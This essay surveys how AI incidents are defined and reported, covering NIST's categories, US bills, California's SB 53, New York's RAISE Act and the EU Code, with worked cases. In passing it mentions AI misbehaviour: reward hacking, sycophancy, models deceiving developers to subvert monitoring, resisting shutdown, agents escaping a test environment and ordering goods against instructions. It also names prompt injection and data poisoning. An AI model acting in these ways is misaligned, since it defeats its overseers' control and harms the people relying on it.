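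### Reasons to start from harm

The best argument for a harm test is that some of the worst AI failures involve no security compromise. In 2018, journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority had used a risk prediction system to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. According to Hoffmann and Frase, the system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, so the authority accused immigrant families disproportionately. It stopped their payments, and many fell into debt. Paeth and colleagues add that many children went into foster care.

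The authority was using its own system for its own purposes, so its security team had no intruder to find. The case would meet the federal policy test only if "law" is read literally to include laws against discrimination. It meets the OECD's definition of an AI incident on several grounds, since it involved financial loss, harm to families and violations of rights.

A definition based on harm also covers injuries and deception. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its model did not reliably recognise people crossing outside a marked crossing. Wei and Heim cite a financial scam in which criminals used general-purpose AI to obtain $25.6 million.

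A harm test defines incidents from the standpoint of the people affected. A family that loses its benefits cares little whether the cause was an intruder, a broken procedure or a system that worked as planned. A developer also cannot improve its record under a harm test by weakening its own rules.

### Reasons not to depend on it

Harm can take years to appear and may have no clear start or end. Paeth and colleagues found it hard to date the Dutch case because nobody knows exactly when the authority introduced the faulty parts of the system, and the damage to families continued after the authority stopped using them. They also had to choose between recording one incident and recording one for each family, which are both defensible but give totals that differ by thousands.

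People also disagree about what harm is. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost wages, from intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination. CSET's annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a nuisance, while others would argue it distressed the referee or the fans.

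Attributing harm to an AI system is difficult even when the harm is obvious. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, so they exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, where staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance. The database's definition could include the crash because it uses the looser word "implicated". In many decisions, the AI's role is harder to isolate. If a bank refuses a loan after considering an AI score, an employee's opinion and the applicant's debts, it may be impossible to tell whether a correct score would have changed the outcome.

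Some harm is visible only in the aggregate. Suppose a hiring tool screens 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women, and recommends 12% of the men but 9% of the women. At the men's rate, it would have recommended another 150 women. The gap is too large to be chance, but a rejected woman knows only that she did not get an interview, not whether she is one of the 150. The affected person's standpoint helps little here, because only someone with all 10,000 results can see the harm.

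The operator has those results but may have no reason to compare them, and it cannot see most other harms. The EU's reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, so a provider that never hears from a wrongly refused borrower faces no deadline. This gives careless providers an advantage over those that investigate complaints.

Definitions that include possible harm solve the problem of delay, but they require someone to judge what was likely to happen. For the leaked model, someone would have to estimate what 400 unknown people might do. The compromise test doesn't require that estimate, but it doesn't help in the Dutch case, no matter how early someone applies it.

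The purposes of collecting these reports are also in tension. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes early detection and accountability among the aims of the EU's reporting duty. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that systems rarely combine learning with accountability. People report fewer mistakes if they expect to be fined for reporting them. A threshold of serious harm may therefore suit a regulator that investigates companies, while a voluntary scheme for learning also needs reports of near misses.

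### What 362 incidents leave out

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% rise does not show that AI systems became more dangerous, because more people used AI in 2025 and journalists may have paid more attention to its failures. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the totals also change because the editors keep adding incidents to past years.

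The choice of scheme makes an even larger difference. The OECD's monitor, which searches the web for media reports and covers hazards as well as incidents, recorded 435 reports in January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

Booth (2026) describes the database in TIME as a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports", so a failure normally has to become public before the editors can record it. In March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English. Hoffmann and Frase conclude that it probably misses many incidents outside English-speaking countries and gives too much weight to harms that make good news stories. It also contains few failures that happened before a product's release, and its reports often lack technical details because developers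 rarely publish them.

These gaps affect some kinds of failure more than others. Newspapers usually report a fatal car crash, but they may never report a biased hiring tool, and a laboratory can keep a near miss secret. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the same false answer may appear as a single entry. The database is therefore useful for finding examples of failures but unreliable for estimating how often they occur.

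Wei and Heim cite a study finding that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied some reports that nobody else had made. To calculate a similar percentage for AI, researchers would need to compare the database with an independent source of harmful failures, such as hospital records or complaints to banks.

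## Laws and guidance that use both tests

A definition that requires an occurrence to meet either the compromise test or the harm test covers more than either test would alone, and a definition that requires both covers less. NIST proposed requiring only one of the two in May 2026. California requires both a compromise and an injury before a developer must report the theft of its model.

### NIST's two categories

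At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon divided AI incidents into attacks on AI and harm from its use or failures. NIST ran separate sessions and discussion groups on each.

| | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | "AI as the object" | "AI as the subject" |
| Test | Compromise, in the JCDC's wording | The AI's development, use or malfunction caused harm |
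| Examples | Prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning, membership inference, compromised suppliers, break-ins to the computers that run a model | Misuse: help with making a bioweapon, state hacking through several accounts, training an uncensored copy. Malfunction: hallucinations, reward hacking, sycophancy, failures in critical infrastructure |

Reward hacking means a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Like the uncensored copy, several of the examples meet the working definition only if harm follows, and most hallucinations (invented facts) never hurt anyone.

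Four cases show how the categories overlap and what they leave out.

| Case | Compromise | Harm | NIST's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder poisons the model that ranks a hospital's emergency patients, and one dies | Yes | Yes | AI cybersecurity incident, though both definitions fit |
| A stranger copies a model's weights and never uses them | Yes | No | AI cybersecurity incident |
| The pharmacy's chatbot recommends an adult dose, and a child falls ill | No | Yes | AI-induced incident |
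| The purchasing agent orders 500 chairs against instructions, and the supplier cancels the order without charge | No | No | Neither |

Raunak and Cihon summarise AI-induced incidents as harm "aside from compromise of security properties", so the hospital death falls only in the cybersecurity category. An estimate of how many people AI has hurt would omit that patient if it counted only AI-induced incidents.

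Neither the JCDC's definition nor NIST's other category covers the cancelled chair order, because the JCDC left out FISMA's policy test and NIST's category requires harm. The agencies' later term, SI control incident, covers the order, but it does not cover a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a rude limerick, because the customer gave the instruction.

The two definitions also treat near misses unevenly. An imminent compromise counts, but harm must already have happened, so there is no AI-induced incident if a pharmacist stops the parent before the child swallows anything. Raunak and Cihon also suggest that NIST could limit the harms it covers, for example to national security and public safety. That limit would probably exclude the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed thousands of families.

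### Part A and a possible Part B

NIST published its findings from the workshop in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its incident response guide, and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and "a possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that "may cause harm". If NIST keeps that wording, Part B could include the near misses that the May definition leaves out.

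Part A, which would extend a guide that response teams already use, is more certain than Part B, which NIST has not committed to. NIST has set no deadline for either. For now, a company whose chatbot recommends dangerous doses has to adapt guidance written for computer intrusions.

Some of the adaptation should be easy because both categories share many practical problems. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop identified much the same difficulties with monitoring, containing and reproducing AI failures as the Japan AI Safety Institute describes. A team has to solve these whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent went wrong by itself, which is a good reason to write the common steps once and use Parts A and B only for what differs.

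Nelson also raised the case of an incident in which only the attacker uses AI. He asked the workshop what guidance would suit teams that now use SP 800-61, since the current revision does not assume that defenders have AI. The GTG-1002 break-ins showed that the victim's work is much the same as after a manual attack, so Part A may need to add little.

### The bills that separated security from safety

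Members of Congress had tried a similar division two years earlier. On 1 May 2024, Senators Warner and Tillis introduced S. 4230, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have set up a voluntary public database, run by NIST, with separate definitions for two kinds of incident:

- An AI safety incident is an event that "increases the risk" that operating an AI system will cause physical or psychological harm, or will lead to a state in which life, health, property or the environment is in danger.
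- An AI security incident is an event that makes it likelier that a system's operation will let outsiders extract information about it, or that makes outsiders better able to manipulate the system and subvert its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Both definitions require only a change in risk, not a compromise or any harm. If an update makes a self-driving car slightly worse at recognising cyclists at dusk, it is a safety incident even before the car meets a cyclist. Likewise, publishing a new method of prompt injection could be a security incident because it makes other people better able to attack, even before anyone uses it. Security specialists would normally call this disclosing a vulnerability.

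Warner and Tillis's bill would have handled the resulting volume of reports by screening incidents after they were reported. NIST's director would have decided whether each one posed a "material" risk that warranted including it in the database, with priority for incidents involving critical infrastructure, severe consequences or widely used systems. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 (2024) lists no later action.

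In September 2024, Representative Ross introduced H.R. 9720, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), with two co-sponsors. The bill used the same two terms but did not define them. It would have required NIST to agree with industry, researchers and civil society on definitions that "sufficiently differentiate" security incidents from safety incidents, assess whether voluntary tracking was worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote five days after its introduction, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) shows no further progress. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

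In June 2026, Ross proposed the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) as replacement text for another bill, H.R. 9333. It would again have NIST distinguish the two kinds of incident, and would add a separate national database of AI flaws. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, and it is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm".

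That definition comes close to filling the gap in NIST's categories. The order for 500 chairs would reveal a flaw, namely whatever let the agent place orders against its instructions. But a database of flaws would list the flaw itself and might not list each time an agent acted on it. If forty companies' agents placed unauthorised orders for the same reason, the database might have only one entry.

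### Triggers and deadlines in three schemes

California, New York and the EU have gone further and written reporting duties for the developers of the most capable models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

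New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same term. Governor Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole original article and became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). The duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

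The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter includes a commitment to report serious incidents.

The table shows what triggers each duty. "Conduct" means something the model does, whatever the consequences.

| Scheme | What must happen | Trigger | Deadline |
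|---|---|---|---|
| California | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury | Compromise and harm | 15 days |
| California | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Harm | 15 days |
| California | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Conduct and harm | 15 days |
| California | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Conduct and increased risk | 15 days |
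| New York | A critical safety incident, in language largely aligned with California's | Apparently the same | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the developer's systems | Compromise | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | Harm | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Harm or a violation of law | 15 days |

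California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. An attack that cost hospitals $900 million and injured nobody would probably not qualify.

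Only California's deception clause applies when nobody has suffered harm. It resembles a narrow policy test, because the model has to work against its developer's controls, but it also requires an increase in catastrophic risk. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so this clause would have been the most likely basis for OpenAI to report it to California. The company would have had to find that its agents had deceived it to get round its controls and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since breaking out of the test environment would not have been enough by itself.

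New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California and a lower standard of proof. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), a developer must report to New York when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but to California only once an incident has definitely occurred. If a developer found good but incomplete evidence that an agent running on its model had caused a fatal accident, it would have three days to inform New York. It could finish its investigation before reporting to California, where the 15 days would start when it discovered that the incident had happened.

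California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so outside victims do not have to rely on the developer to report them. Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face that penalty.

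### A theft of weights with no known injury

On Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. It finds no sign that anyone has used the copy. The developer operates in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code.

| Scheme | Must the developer report the theft? | If it later learns that someone used the copy to kill a person |
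|---|---|---|
| California | No | Within 15 days of discovering this |
| New York | Probably not | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing it |
| EU Code | Yes, by Saturday 6 March | Within 10 days of learning that the model was involved |

California's clause on model weights requires both a compromise and harm, and the theft meets only the first requirement. The weights are property, because the legislature defined property to include intangible property, but losing them doesn't count as harm under this clause. Property damage counts only under the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the damage to come from something the model does, and here a person copied a file.

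Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not cover the theft either. It applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. If the developer learned on Tuesday that the thief planned to attack a hospital on Thursday, it would surely call the police, but the clause on stolen weights would not oblige it to.

This result fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. In its findings, the legislature called for authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a stolen frontier model is clearly an emerging risk. If someone used the copy six months later, state officials might not learn of the theft until after a death, when the file could have spread widely. They might not learn of it even then, because investigators would have to connect the death to the stolen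 copy.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting rules. Under the whistleblower protections, a theft of weights qualifies if it results in death, injury or "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not affect the developer's duty to report. A theft that caused only financial loss could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower protections but not under the reporting rules.

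New York's deadline and its "reasonably believe" standard affect how soon a developer must report and how sure it must be, but not which events it must report. If the amended Act kept California's requirement of death or bodily injury, which seems likely given the effort to align the two laws, the theft falls outside New York's law too.

The EU's Code gives the clearest answer because it mentions the exfiltration of weights, meaning their removal from the developer's systems. The developer has five days to report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code covers incidents in which the developer's model was involved, and this seems to include the theft of its weights, even though the model does nothing in the theft. Otherwise, the mention of exfiltration would cover little except a model that copies itself.

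The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran proposed in June 2026, would also require the developer to report the theft to the Commerce Department within seven days, by 8 March. The bill covers an attempted theft too, if the developer judges that it had "a credible prospect" of succeeding. S. 4230 would have classified the completed theft as a security incident, because the thief can study the copy to find ways of manipulating the original, and also as a safety incident, because the thief can run the copy to hurt people.

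### Wider coverage, more reports and more disputes

Accepting either test catches the stolen weights before anyone uses them, and also catches the wrong dose that no security team would see. The EU's Code does this for the most capable models, and Moran's bill goes further. It would require reports of:

- conduct, such as attempts to deceive operators or resist shutdown;
- actual, and some attempted, thefts of weights;
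- dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or large cyberattacks;
- near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

The near-miss clause applies only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a third party's actions or luck. This limit is sensible because a safeguard that worked needs less attention from a regulator than a disaster that one alert third party prevented. The open-source maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in the UK test was such a third party, though his project might not have been important enough to meet the clause's other condition.

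The capability clauses are harder to justify as incident reporting. A model that could help build a weapon is dangerous, but nothing has happened. A government may have good reasons to want that information, and could ask for it in a regular risk assessment, as California does. If an office records capability notices and theft reports under one heading, its annual total of "incidents" will mean very little.

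Duplicate reports are the main drawback of wide coverage. If an agent under evaluation breaks into another company, the agencies' October practices advise the laboratory to meet any legal duty to report to CISA and to share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. The laboratory may also have to report to the EU's AI Office. Each recipient may ask for different details by a different date, while the staff who know the answers are still trying to contain the agent.

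The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, warned against deadlines that "don't allow for thorough analysis" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for NIST's workshop. It also advised governments to define reporting precisely and ensure that voluntary information sharing does not accidentally trigger a legal duty. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the point about accidental triggers is reasonable. A company will send its competitors fewer warnings if it expects them to count as formal admissions. The concern about deadlines is easier to resolve. Under both California and Moran, the developer files a short first report and adds to it later.

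To reduce duplication, California lets its Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead. If it makes this declaration and fails to follow the text, it violates state law. A voluntary federal guide would therefore become binding on every developer that opted in, if the state designated it. New York's new office may also approve federal alternatives, Davis Polk reports.

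Under Warner and Tillis's proposal for the database in S. 4230, NIST would have given all reports of the same incident a single identifier. Developers would still have had to fill in several forms, but an incident like the GTG-1002 campaign would not have been counted more than once.

Disputes over category matter most when only one category carries a duty. Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to order medicines. The agent orders ten times the right dose, and a patient dies. If this was a "loss of control", California's SB 53 requires the developer to report it. If it was an ordinary mistake by a system that remained under control, none of the four clauses clearly applies. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and the developer is the first to judge which description fits.

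NIST's categories create less pressure of this kind because they carry no penalties. They can still slow a response if staff have to choose between Part A and Part B before they know the cause. If a hospital's model starts misreading scans, the team should contain the failure first and assign the category once it has evidence. The same order applies to an agent that an attacker may have hijacked.

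ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records that contain that evidence. It also reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to notify customers of incidents. Without such terms, the hospital's legal duty could depend on a cause that only its supplier can establish.

An independent investigator could settle some of these disputes. In September 2026 Senator Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board could examine the same failure as both a compromise and a cause of harm. It would have no regulatory powers, so a developer would have less to fear from its findings than from a regulator's.
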